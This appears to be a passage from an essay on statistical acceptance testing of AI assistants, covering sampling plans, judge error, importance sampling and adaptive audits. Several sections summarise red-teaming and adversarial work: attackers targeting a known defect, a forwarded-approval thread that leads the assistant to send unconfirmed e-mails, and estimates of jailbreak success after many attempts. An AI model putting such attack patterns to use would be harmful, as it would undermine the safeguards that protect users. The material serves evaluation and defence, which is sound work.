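The item sampled should be a response, not a prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran the language model Llama 3.1 8B 20 times on each prompt, with different random seeds and settings, and labelled each prompt by the majority of its responses. A single run agreed with that label 92.5% of the time, so a tester who labels each prompt from one run will mislabel about one in 13. An acceptance plan doesn't need to label prompts. One response to each of 628 random requests is a valid sample of responses, and it covers more requests than the same number of responses with repeated runs would.

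The lot is harder to define. The blog post warns against mixing workflows, because the failure rate belongs to the process that produced the items. This year's e-mail summaries and this week's database changes therefore do not form a single lot. Treating a model version as the lot is also difficult, because a product contains more than the model. If the firm edits the assistant's instructions, connects a new tool or changes how it shortens long threads, the conditions are no longer "essentially the same", even if the model's name has not changed. A sensible lot is the complete configuration, and any change to it starts a new lot.

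There are also no agreed quality levels, and statisticians can calculate n and c only after somebody else has chosen the two rates. The blog post suggests an acceptable level of 4% for cosmetic faults in generated documentation and 0.1% for wrong refund decisions, which it calls business choices. For the most capable general-purpose models, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the acceptance of overall risk as underdeveloped. Companies mostly rely on thresholds for what a model can do, and it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

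### Where the factory model breaks down

Whether a casting is defective doesn't depend on who buys it. An AI system's defects lie in software that every request shares, so its failure rate depends on which requests arrive and can change even if the system doesn't. For example, the missing confirmation check in the office assistant's calendar tool affected ten of 200,000 requests a month. A random sample of 299 requests would have only a 1.5% chance of including one of them. If the firm then advertises the calendar feature and 2,000 such requests arrive each month, the failure rate from this defect alone rises from 0.005% to about 1%. The original acceptance decision was correct for the old mix of requests but can't be relied on for the new one.

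An adversary makes the same problem worse. The assistant whose single defect gives it a failure rate of 0.05% passes the 299-case plan 86% of the time and the 628-case plan almost always. An attacker who knows the defect sends only the affected kind of request and succeeds half the time. Random sampling accounts for chance in which past requests are drawn, but the attacker doesn't choose requests that way. An acceptance plan can therefore support a claim about ordinary users, but a claim about attackers needs separate evidence.

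The tables assume that inspectors make no mistakes, but factory inspectors do, and so do automatic checks of an AI system's work. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) measured how often such checks approved wrong repairs by the language model gpt-oss-20b to programs that had stopped working after a software library changed. A check on one typical input accepted 51.7% of the wrong repairs that ran without an error message. Adding an unusual input reduced that to 11.4%.

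If the office assistant's judge missed 51.7% of failures, an assistant with a 1% failure rate would pass the 299-case plan 24% of the time instead of 5%, and the firm would need 619 cases to bring that back down to 5%. If the judge missed 11.4%, the same assistant would pass the 299-case plan 7% of the time. False alarms affect a zero-failure plan even more. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable outputs, the firm would reject a perfect assistant 95% of the time.

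A firm can reduce both errors by using automatic checks to find suspicious cases and people to decide on them. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) did this in an audit of 610 outputs that had passed an automatic comparison of numerical results. Five further checks flagged suspicious outputs but were not used to decide whether an output was valid. Two engineers independently reviewed the flagged outputs, and the review also covered every unflagged output. Reviewing the unflagged outputs takes a lot of work, but without it nobody would have known what the checks had missed.

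Repairs are the other major difference. When a factory rejects a lot, inspectors can examine every item and replace the bad ones. NIST calculates that with lots of 10,000 items, samples of 52 and up to three defects allowed, the average defect rate after inspection never exceeds about 3.7%, however bad the incoming lots are. This maximum occurs when 6% of incoming items are defective, and inspectors then examine an average of 3,836 items per lot.

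The same procedure works for a batch of agent output, because correcting one draft does not alter the others. If three of 50 sampled code changes are defective, the blog post recommends that people read the rest of the batch and also audit the workflow's recent output. This does not work for a rejected model version, because nobody can inspect all of its future responses. Retraining the model or rewriting its instructions may also change its response to any request, including those in the sample that passed. The repaired version is therefore a new lot, and the earlier sample no longer counts towards its acceptance.

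The plan can accept a system that fails two of 628 cases, but the Department of Defense states that an acceptable quality level gives a supplier no right to supply any defective item. The firm should still investigate both failures. If it fixes their cause before release, it has to draw a new sample from the fixed version.

### Deming's objection

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming thought that much acceptance sampling was a waste of money. Puntel traces Deming's argument to a 1943 theorem by Alexander Mood. By that theorem, if a stable process makes each item defective with the same probability, independently of the others, the number of defects in a sample is independent of the number in the rest of the lot.

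Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 0.1% of its e-mails and works in batches of 500. An inspector reads 299 e-mails from each batch and rejects the batch if any of them breaks the rule. About 26% of batches fail. The 201 unread e-mails contain an average of 0.2 violations whether the batch passed or failed, because only chance determines which batches fail.

Deming proposed comparing costs instead. Let k₁ be the cost of inspecting one item and k₂ the cost of letting a bad one through. His rule is to inspect nothing if the defect rate p is less than k₁/k₂, and everything if p is greater. Suppose checking an e-mail costs $0.50 and each unconfirmed one costs $200. The boundary is then 0.25%, so an assistant with a rate of 0.05% would need no checks, while one with a rate of 1% should have a person approve every e-mail. Under this rule, inspecting part of a lot is never cheaper than the better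 choice between inspecting all of it and none of it.

Defenders of sampling reply that the rule requires information firms rarely have. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) lists four assumptions behind the rule. Puntel focuses on p, which must be known and stable. Firms have to inspect to learn p, and they have to repeat the inspection because well-run processes sometimes go wrong. The costs are also disputable, and an unsure analyst may exaggerate k₂ and end up inspecting everything. Puntel adds that control charts, which Deming's followers prefer, also depend on samples, so Mood's theorem applies equally to them.

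How strongly the objection applies to an AI system depends on what the firm is deciding. Before releasing a version, the firm does not know p and learns about it from the sample. Mood's theorem, which holds for a fixed p, does not make that information worthless. Deming is right about successive batches from the same agent doing the same work on the same kind of material. Once the firm has a good estimate of the agent's failure rate, accepting one batch and rejecting the next achieves little. Batch inspection is worthwhile when batches really differ, for instance because a tool was down one night or a new customer sends unusual documents.

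### Switching rules for successive versions

Dodge intended each sampling plan to be used as part of a system. In a 1942 passage that NIST quotes, he described a system that protects the consumer and encourages the producer to control the process, by inspecting more when quality has been poor and less when it has been good. MIL-STD-105 does this through switching rules.

Inspection starts at the normal level. If two out of five or fewer consecutive lots fail, it is tightened, usually by allowing fewer defects in the same sample size. It returns to normal after five consecutive lots pass. If a total of five lots fail under tightened inspection, the buyer stops accepting lots by sampling until the supplier has taken corrective action, then resumes at the tightened level. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* charts these rules for both the military standard and its civilian counterpart.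 *MIL-STD-1916*, the later military standard, also requires the supplier to correct the cause of the defects before inspection can return to normal.

The firm could apply the same rules to successive versions of the office assistant. Suppose the normal plan allows two failures in 628 cases and the tightened plan allows one. Tightening reduces the consumer's risk from 5% to 1.3% when the failure rate is 1%, but raises the producer's risk from about 3% to 13% when the failure rate is 0.1%.

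The advantage is that a series of decisions can detect a failure rate that a single decision often misses. A version with a failure rate of 0.5% passes the normal plan 39% of the time. But if five successive versions all have that rate, there is a 92% probability that at least two will fail and the firm will switch to tightened inspection. If all five have a rate of 0.1%, the firm will switch by mistake less than 1% of the time. With the 299-case plan, which allows no failures, it would switch by mistake 39% of the time. A firm that uses switching rules should therefore choose a plan with a low producer's risk.

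The military standard counts only a lot's first inspection towards switching, not resubmissions. This restriction matters more for software because it is so easy to resubmit. A firm that kept testing one unchanged version on fresh samples of 299 would have about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts, even if the version had a failure rate of 1%.

It is more doubtful whether a record of good versions should also earn lighter inspection. The standard permits reduced inspection after ten lots in a row have passed, if the samples contained few defects and production is steady. This rule is meant for a supplier who makes the same part in the same way. A new model version may have different training data and tools, in which case the good record belongs to a different process. Tightening requires less similarity between versions, because two failed releases are a reason to doubt the firm's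 development and testing, whatever the next version contains. A firm could reasonably adopt the rules for tightening and stopping without the one for reduced inspection.

### Acceptance plans in recent AI work

Examples of complete acceptance plans in AI evaluation are scarce, but several recent studies use parts of one. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, used language models to select studies and extract data. The author checked the models' decisions, and an engineer who could not see those decisions recoded random samples of 322 abstracts, 186 full texts and 139 rows of data. Of the 53 sampled abstracts that the engineer would have included, the models had excluded two, or 3.8% (95% interval about 0.5% to 13%). The review used sound sampling from a finite lot to estimate error and settle disagreements, but an acceptance plan would also have fixed in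 advance how many wrong exclusions would force a complete rescreening.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested whether an automated evaluator raises false alarms on components without a fault. The study decided in advance to accept the evaluator if the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate was below 20%. There were no false alarms among 20 components, which gives a bound of 13.9%. One false alarm would have raised the bound to 21.6%, above the limit, so in effect this was a plan with n = 20 and c = 0. The study based the decision on the 20 components rather than the 54 combinations of component and operating condition, which would have given a more favorable bound of 5.4%. It also limits the claim to the kinds of component in the sample.

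The most developed example comes from industry. Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, propose a four-step method, SCFC, and apply it to two AI systems that companies already use. First, the people responsible for the product set a minimum for some measure of performance. Evaluators then draw a random sample in which each important kind of case has its proper share. In the third step, they estimate a 95% confidence interval by bootstrapping: a program draws 1,000 new samples from the original one, with replacement, and records how much the result varies. Finally, they calculate a capability index:

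index = (mean − minimum) / (mean − lower end of the interval).

An index below 1 means the system is unacceptable, and an index above 2 counts as excellent. The index exceeds 1 exactly when the whole interval lies above the minimum, so the method amounts to an acceptance test in different notation.

The first system estimates free deck space on offshore oil platforms from photographs. Its estimates had to fall within an expert's range for at least 70% of images. They did so for 35 of 42, or 83%, with an interval of 71.4% to 92.9% and an index of 1.12. Albertini and colleagues conclude that the company can consider deploying the system, with continued monitoring. The second system detects credit card fraud and had to catch at least 98% of cases. It caught 8,951 of 9,033, or 99.1%, with an index of 1.98. The interval used for that index is nearly three times as wide as a simple calculation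 from 9,033 cases would give, so the index may understate the evidence.

Four practitioners, two of whom had worked on the systems, said in interviews that the method was suitable. One asked what the index adds when a result is far from the limit. The interviews are weak evidence that the method improves decisions, because there were so few interviewees and the researchers were presenting their own method.

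The deck-space test is equivalent to an acceptance plan with n = 42 and c = 7. With 42 images and a minimum success rate of 70%, the index exceeds 1 only if the system makes at most seven errors, and it made exactly seven. If the images were a random sample (experts had judged them representative), the consumer's risk is 3.8%, which most buyers would accept. But the producer's risk is high, which the index does not show. A system with a true success rate of 83%, the rate observed here, would fail the test 40% of the time.

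## Can targeted tests be converted into a failure rate?

An acceptance plan draws most of its cases from routine requests, because most use is routine. Testers can concentrate on suspicious requests instead and still estimate the failure rate in use, but only if they know each case's probability of selection and if every kind of request that might fail had some chance of being selected.

### Inverse-probability weighting

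Suppose the office assistant has a second fault and sometimes writes to the wrong recipient (the figures for this fault are all invented). The firm suspects this happens more often in tasks with attachments, which make up 5% of use, so it uses half of its 1,000 tests on them. It draws the requests at random from a month's log, separately for tasks with and without attachments.

| | With attachments | All other requests |
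|---|---|---|
| Requests in the month | 10,000 | 190,000 |
| Tests | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of selection | 5% | 0.26% |
| Requests that each test stands for | 20 | 380 |
| Failures found | 40 | 1 |
| Estimated failures in the month | 800 | 380 |

The raw failure rate, 41 in 1,000 or 4.1%, is not a fair estimate for all requests, because those with attachments were 19 times as likely to be tested as the others. It would imply 8,200 misdirected e-mails a month. To correct for this, the firm divides each failure by its chance of selection, so a failure with an attachment counts as 20 and any other failure counts as 380. The estimated total is 1,180 failures among 200,000 requests, or 0.59%.

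For a log of N requests, the calculation is

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the tested cases.

Here yᵢ is 1 if case i fails and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is its chance of selection. If the firm repeated the draw many times, case i would enter the test in a fraction πᵢ of the draws and count yᵢ/πᵢ each time, so its average contribution would be yᵢ. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning its average over all possible draws equals the true rate. If the firm's suspicion about attachments is wrong, the estimate is still unbiased but less precise.

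The estimate in this example is imprecise. The one failure among the other requests accounts for a third of it. Without that failure the estimate would have been 0.40%, and with a second it would have been 0.78%. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is about 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for 1,000 requests drawn at random from all use. The firm ran too many of its tests on attachments. With 240 tests on attachments and 760 on other requests, the standard error would have been 0.18.

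Weighting cannot correct for leaving out requests that had no chance of selection. If the firm had left out all requests in foreign languages, and these were 2% of use, the 0.59% failure rate would apply only to the other 98%. The overall rate could then be anywhere from 0.58%, if the assistant never fails on foreign-language requests, to 2.58%, if it always does.

### Importance sampling for rare failures

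Oversampling a group helps little when failures are rare in every group that testers can name. They can instead draw cases from an artificial source in which failures are common, and correct for the difference. Statisticians call this source the proposal and the method importance sampling. If p(x) is the probability of case x in the distribution of interest, q(x) its probability under the proposal, and h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

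failure rate = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over cases drawn from the proposal q, with each failure weighted by p(x)/q(x). A failure that is 1,000 times as likely under q as under p has a weight of 1/1,000.

Importance sampling works well for a language model's responses to a fixed query, because anyone with access to the model can calculate the exact probability of each response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used altered versions of five models as proposal distributions. They tuned each proposal on 10% of 313 harmful queries, then held it fixed and drew 1,000 responses per query. The weighted estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary responses. They report that, across all their experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than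 ordinary sampling.

Angell and colleagues could not check their smallest estimates with this comparison, because they excluded queries that produced no harmful output in 10,000 ordinary responses. One of their estimates is as low as 5 × 10⁻¹². The ordinary estimates are also noisy for rare failures. For example, ten harmful responses in 10,000 give a 95% interval of 0.048% to 0.18% for the failure rate.

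A precise estimate for one query is also a poor guide to the failure rate in use. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each query. For one query to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful response was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst paraphrase. Estimating a failure rate in use requires sampling queries as well as responses, and nobody can calculate the probability that a user will send a particular query.

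### When the proposal misses a region

The weighted estimate becomes unreliable when the proposal rarely draws a kind of case that fails. Suppose the assistant picks the wrong recipient only when two contacts share a name or when a contact has changed employer. Each situation makes up one request in 10,000 and always leads to a failure, so the true failure rate is 0.02%. The firm knows only about shared names, so its proposal draws them half of the time and draws changed employers once in a million.

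In a test of 1,000 draws, each failure with a shared name counts 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 999 out of 1,000 such tests, no changed employer appears and the estimate is about 0.01%, half the true rate. In the remaining test, a changed employer appears and counts 100, which raises the estimate to about 10%. The average over all tests is correct, as expected in theory, but almost every individual estimate is wrong. The firm would usually have no warning of this, because an interval calculated from the usual test's own results runs from 0.0094% to 0.0106%. The true standard error is 0.32 percentage points, seven times that of 1,000 plain random requests. If the proposal never drew changed employers, the estimate would stay at 0.01% however many cases the firm tested.

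One safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the cases from actual use. If that share is 10%, no failure can have a weight above 10, and the standard error in the example falls to 0.10 percentage points. That is still twice the figure for plain random sampling, because the testers suspected only one of the two causes. Angell and colleagues mix the original model into the proposal at every token (a word or part of a word). This gives every possible response some chance of being sampled, but the weights multiply from token to token, so a long response can still have a very large weight.

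Importance sampling can also miss a rare event entirely. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied events in small language models with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Earlier methods often found no inputs that trigger such an event and returned an estimate of zero, even though the estimators are unbiased in principle.

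Parulekar and Liu instead adapted multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one case in ten reaches the first level of some score, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on for six levels, the event has a probability of one in a million, but each step only requires estimating a probability of one in ten. Their version works on the model's internal activations and uses a fitted approximation of their distribution, so its estimates are biased wherever the approximation is poor. It often beat the strongest earlier method when the error measure penalized overestimates and underestimates equally. When the measure penalized underestimates much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

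### Changing the proposal during the test

Testers rarely know a good proposal at the start, so they may want to improve it as results come in. This does not bias the estimate if they fix each new proposal before drawing from it, give every kind of failure some chance of being drawn, and weight each case using the probability that applied when they drew it. The expected value of the next weighted result is then the true failure rate, whatever the earlier results were, and so is the expected value of the average over a fixed number of draws.

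For example, the firm could use half of its first 500 tests on attachments, learn that this is too many, and use 24% of the next 500 on them. A failure with an attachment then has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 in the first 500 tests and 0.05/0.24 = 0.21 in the next 500. Applying the later weight to the earlier failures would bias the estimate, and so would dropping the early tests because their result looked odd.

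Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, redistribute effort while the model is still writing. A program might start 100 responses to one prompt, each with a weight of 0.01. At set points it pauses and groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in a failure. Suppose four seem likely to fail and 96 do not. The program gives each group 50 places, fills them with copies of responses drawn at random from that group, and divides the group's total weight equally among them. Each of the 50 copies in the likely-to-fail group then has a weight of 0.04/50 = 0.0008. If five of them end in a failure and no other response does, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0008 = 0.4%. An estimate from 100 ordinary responses could only be a whole percentage.

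Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased for any way of grouping, provided that every occupied group keeps at least one place, although a bad grouping makes the estimate less precise. All the text comes from the original model, so testers can reuse the responses if they later change the definition of failure. But the 50 copies descend from at most four responses, so they contain much less information than 50 independent ones.

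### Extrapolating from the worst queries

All these estimators need failures in the test, even if the testers provoke them artificially. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures that have not yet occurred. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use the highest values in a small test to predict the highest value in a much larger deployment.

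They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that for the highest scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they use the line to find the score that a share 1/n of queries should exceed, then convert that score back into a probability. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, partly supports the straight line, because the maxima of many distributions approach a form that implies it, though the maxima of others take a different form.

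In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability p above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p above one in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two thirds as large. The straight line implies that −ln p shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should therefore have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the one-in-1,000 threshold were a third as high, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 1.7% to 0.3%.

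For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model generate 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. They mostly scored each query by the probability of one specific harmful sentence in response, and used the scores of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, though 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword indicating harm, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

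The method also assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they differ. The assumption fails if an attacker adapts to the model, or if a firm forecasts from prompts written by a red team and applies the result to ordinary users. Even when the distributions match, the ten highest scores may come from an ordinary kind of query while a rarer and worse kind is missing from the test. The office assistant's calendar requests, ten in 200,000, would be missing from 95% of tests with 1,000 requests, and the other scores would not reveal them.

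### Success after N attempts

A firm may instead want to know how well the assistant would resist a persistent attacker. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in N attempts, using a test with far fewer attempts per request. The obvious method, estimating each request's success probability separately, gives a probability of zero to a request that failed in all 100 test attempts, and so counts it as safe no matter how many more attempts are made.

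Feng and colleagues assume instead that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They also assume that attempts on the same request are independent. A program finds the parameters that best explain the number of successes per request. For large N, the forecast from a test with n attempts is

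success after N = 1 − (1 − success after n) × (n/N)ᵅ.

If 60% of requests resist 100 attempts, 19% should resist 1,000 when α is 0.5, and 38% should when α is 0.2. The lower α means that more of the requests are very hard to break.

Feng and colleagues tested their method on 159 requests and 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge. To measure the true values, they made 10,000 attempts on each request in every combination. When the method used 100 attempts to forecast the result of 1,000, its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In the worst case, it predicted 82.5% when the true value was 88.6%. Its forecasts were too low in nine of the 12 combinations, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety estimate.

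Nine combinations passed a test of fit to the beta distribution, one was marginal and two failed, partly because unusually many requests almost always or almost never succeeded. Assuming a beta distribution also implies that every request eventually succeeds. If a software check always blocks 20% of requests, the success rate can never exceed 80%, and a forecast for a very large N will be too high. Feng and colleagues describe a version with a separate share of unbreakable requests, but no finite test can distinguish an unbreakable request from one that succeeds once in a billion attempts.

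Their tenfold extrapolation is better supported than a thousandfold one would be. Feng and colleagues also point out that the fitted parameters are specific to one set of requests, one attacker and one judge. A firm would therefore have to fit them again for a different kind of attack.

### A model scores and people check

The log records who the assistant emailed but not who the user meant, so a person has to read each case. Reading 20,000 random requests at two minutes each would take about 670 hours. A language model can score all of them cheaply, and people can check a selected subset.

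Suppose the model flags 400 of the 20,000 requests. People check all 400 and find 98 real failures. They also check 980 requests drawn at random from the 19,600 that the model passed, and find one more. Each passed request had a one in 20 chance of being drawn, so that failure counts as 20. The estimate is therefore 118 failures in 20,000, or 0.59%, and the checks take 46 hours of human work. Counting every flag as a failure would have given 2%, while checking only the flagged requests would have given 0.49%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the failures that the model missed, because one failure in 980 is compatible with an overall rate of up to about 1.05%.

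Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, design a cheaper procedure for a firm that only has to decide between two failure rates, such as the acceptable and rejectable levels of an acceptance plan. For each item, a program chooses whether to have it scored by the model, by a person, or by the model first and then by a person if the model's score leaves enough doubt. The program tracks how much better one rate explains the evidence than the other, and stops when the difference is large enough. If the items run out first, a fallback test fixed in advance determines the decision. Model scores that nobody checks still count as evidence, with an allowance for the model's error rates. The procedure keeps both the producer's and the consumer's risk within their limits.

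In numerical experiments, the method cost up to 36% less than the cheaper of purely human and purely automatic testing as the price of human review varied, and up to 39% less as the error limits became stricter. The savings were largest when human review was moderately priced.

These guarantees assume that human verdicts are correct and that the firm knows the judge model's error rates. If the firm doesn't know them, Ham and colleagues estimate them from a pilot sample scored by both the model and people, and add a safety margin for the uncertainty. The pilot must be large when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.59%, 1,000 random requests contain about six failures, too few to tell whether the model misses one in ten or one in three. The pilot's outputs must also resemble those in the main test, because judges tend to do worse on the outputs an adaptive search produces.

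### Prompts written by hand

None of these methods can turn the red team's 12 failures in 400 probes into a failure rate. Nobody knows how likely a red-teamer was to write any particular prompt. Many of her prompts also don't appear in any log, so they don't represent a known number of real requests. Statisticians can calculate selection probabilities in adaptive cluster sampling because this survey design uses a fixed rule to inspect the neighbours of each find, but a red-teamer chooses prompts by hunch.

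Statisticians can sometimes repair a hand-picked sample by adjusting for known characteristics. In *A note on efficient audit sample selection*, Boeschoten, Scholtus and van Delden (2021) start with cases an auditor has already examined and choose which cases to add or drop to make the sample representative. This requires that, among cases with the same recorded characteristics, selection is unrelated to the true result. Boeschoten and colleagues point out that auditors can ensure this for a sample they draw themselves, but for an inherited sample it may depend on having recorded the right characteristics. A red-teamer deliberately breaks this requirement when she picks, from all the requests with attachments, the ones she expects the system to fail on.

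Cases that a reviewer picks by hand from a log are easier to use, because they belong to a known population. Suppose she picks 50 suspicious requests from the month's 200,000, and 20 are failures. Each of those 20 counts as one failure. The firm then draws 1,000 requests at random from the other 199,950. If two of them are failures, each represents about 200 failures, so the estimate for the month is 420 failures, or 0.21% of requests.

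If the red team's prompts did not come from a log, the firm also needs a random sample of logged requests. The red team's main finding was the forwarded thread containing a colleague's approval. Suppose that six of 2,000 random requests from the log, or 0.3%, contain such a thread, and that the assistant fails on 60 of 300 random requests of this kind, or 20%. This failure mode therefore adds about 0.3% × 20% = 0.06% to the failure rate in use, or 120 unconfirmed e-mails a month. Most of the uncertainty comes from having found only six threads, a count consistent with about 45 to 260 e-mails a month. A program that could recognise such threads in the whole log would remove this source of uncertainty.

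This calculation uses the red team's description of the kind of request that fails, but not its failure count. The random sample also covers requests that the red team never thought of. If the firm tests 1,000 random requests of all other kinds and finds no failures, those kinds could still produce up to about 600 unconfirmed e-mails a month, five times the estimate for the failure mode that the red team found.

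## Can a test be valid when each case depends on earlier results?

Adaptive testing can determine whether an AI system falls below a required standard on some sizeable kind of request. This is a simpler question than how often the system fails in use, which a red team's failure count does not measure. Statisticians can keep the rate of false alarms under a chosen limit even if the tester picks each kind of request based on earlier results and stops whenever she likes. An ordinary significance test does not guarantee that limit under these conditions.

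Suppose the firm also requires at least 90% of the office assistant's summaries of e-mail threads to list every open point (all figures for this requirement are invented). Someone has to read the whole thread to check each summary, so the tester wants to stop as soon as she has enough evidence.

### How repeated looks produce false alarms

The usual tool is the p-value, which here is the probability of at least as many failures as the test produced if the assistant succeeded exactly 90% of the time. If a tester plans 20 cases, calculates the p-value once at the end and rejects the assistant when the value is 5% or less, she will reject it for five or more failures. Her chance of rejecting an assistant that just meets the requirement is then 4.3%. If she instead calculates the p-value after every case and rejects the assistant at the first value of 5% or less, two bad summaries at the start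 are enough for rejection, and her chance of rejecting the same assistant within 20 cases rises to 9.1%.

In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) calculated how the problem grows in trials of two equally effective treatments, where any reported difference is a false alarm.

| Number of looks at the 5% level | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
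| Chance of a false alarm | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% | 53% |

A false alarm is certain if the number of looks is unlimited, because chance fluctuations will eventually cross any fixed significance level. Five independent tests would have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance is lower for five looks because each look reuses the data from the earlier ones, as the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* points out.

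Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter significance level for each look at the data, for example 1.58% for five looks or 1.06% for ten. He applied it to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and last analysis, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one treatment and 23 of 67 on the other. This difference would have been significant at the 5% level in a single test, but it was not significant at the 1.58% level, so Pocock considered it interesting but inconclusive. His correction requires investigators to decide in advance how many looks they will take, which a red team can rarely do.

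The same mistake occurs in AI evaluation. A common way to check whether a judge model has changed is to compare its scores with human labels over a rolling window and run a 5% significance test whenever a new score arrives. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), this method raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

### From Wald's test to a bet

Abraham Wald's sequential test compares two hypotheses after each case. In this example, the null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the assistant succeeds 90% of the time, and the alternative is that it succeeds 70% of the time. A failure has a probability of 10% under the null and 30% under the alternative, so each failure multiplies the evidence against the assistant by 3. Each success multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The product of these factors over all cases so far is the likelihood ratio.

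| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Evidence | 0.78 | 2.33 | 1.81 | 1.41 | 4.23 | 3.29 | 9.88 | 7.68 | 23.05 |

Wald stops when the ratio rises above an upper limit or falls below a lower one. For error rates of 5% in both directions, his approximate limits are 19 and 1/19. Twelve successes in a row would take the ratio below 1/19, and Wald would accept the assistant. Accepting it requires all the cases to come from one population. A tester who has picked an easy kind of thread twelve times has learnt little about the other kinds, so adaptive testing can use only the upper limit.

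The calculation is easier to extend if we treat it as a bet. The tester starts with $1 and bets on each result before she sees it, at odds that would be fair if the success rate were 90%. A dollar on failure then pays $10, and a dollar on success pays $1.11. She puts 30% of her money on failure and 70% on success, so a failure triples her money and a success leaves her with 78% of it, as in the likelihood ratio. If the success rate is 90%, her expected return on each dollar is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 = $1. If the assistant is better than required, she loses money on average. At a success rate of 95%, she keeps an average of 89 cents of each dollar.

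Now suppose the null hypothesis is that the success rate is at least 90% in every kind of thread. Under this hypothesis, no kind of thread offers her a profitable bet on failure, so she may use any method to choose the kind, including one based on earlier results. She may also vary her stake on failure, as long as it is at least 10% of her money. A smaller stake would amount to a bet on success, which is profitable if the assistant exceeds the requirement. She must place each bet before seeing the result, and the case must be drawn at random from the kind she has chosen.

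Her money is an example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence. If the null hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when she stops. Her decision to stop may depend on everything she has seen but not on future results. Ramdas and Wang write in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2024) that such quantities have appeared in statistics for most of a century, although the name is only about five years old.

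Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, turns this into a test. If the null hypothesis is true, an e-process has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α, which is 20 when α is 5%. Suppose a tester stops as soon as she has $20. If she had more than a 5% chance of getting there, her expected money would be more than 5% of $20, which is $1. But under the null hypothesis, the expected value of an e-process is never more than 1. So the tester who saw four failures in nine cases, and whose evidence had reached 23, can reject the null hypothesis with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, no matter why she stopped. Election auditors use the same tools to check ballots.

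With this bet, an assistant that succeeds exactly 90% of the time has a 2.1% chance of reaching the threshold within 20 cases, compared with 9.1% for the repeated p-value. The true rate is below 5% partly because a failure often raises the evidence well above 20, and partly because the test ends while some money remains in runs that haven't reached the threshold. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) adds another cause. The expected evidence shrinks if the bets are worse than fair, as they are when the assistant exceeds the requirement.

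This flexibility weakens the conclusion the tester can draw from the same results. If she had fixed nine cases in advance, four failures would have given a p-value of 0.8%, but her e-process only guarantees 1/23, or 4.3%. Her results also depend on how close her bet is to the true failure rate. When the success rate is 70%, her bet on a 30% failure rate is correct, and the evidence takes about 20 cases to reach the threshold. When the success rate is 85%, the assistant still breaks the requirement, but the evidence tends to shrink because she bet on twice the true failure rate. The evidence tends to grow only if the success rate is below about 81%.

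### The model's null and the auditor's null

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, apply this method to the search for failure modes. They define a failure mode as a subgroup that makes up at least a share ε of the input population and has an average score below a required level q. The usual definition has no minimum size.

Their first hypothesis, the model's null, is that there is no failure mode:

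every subgroup of size at least ε has an average score of at least q.

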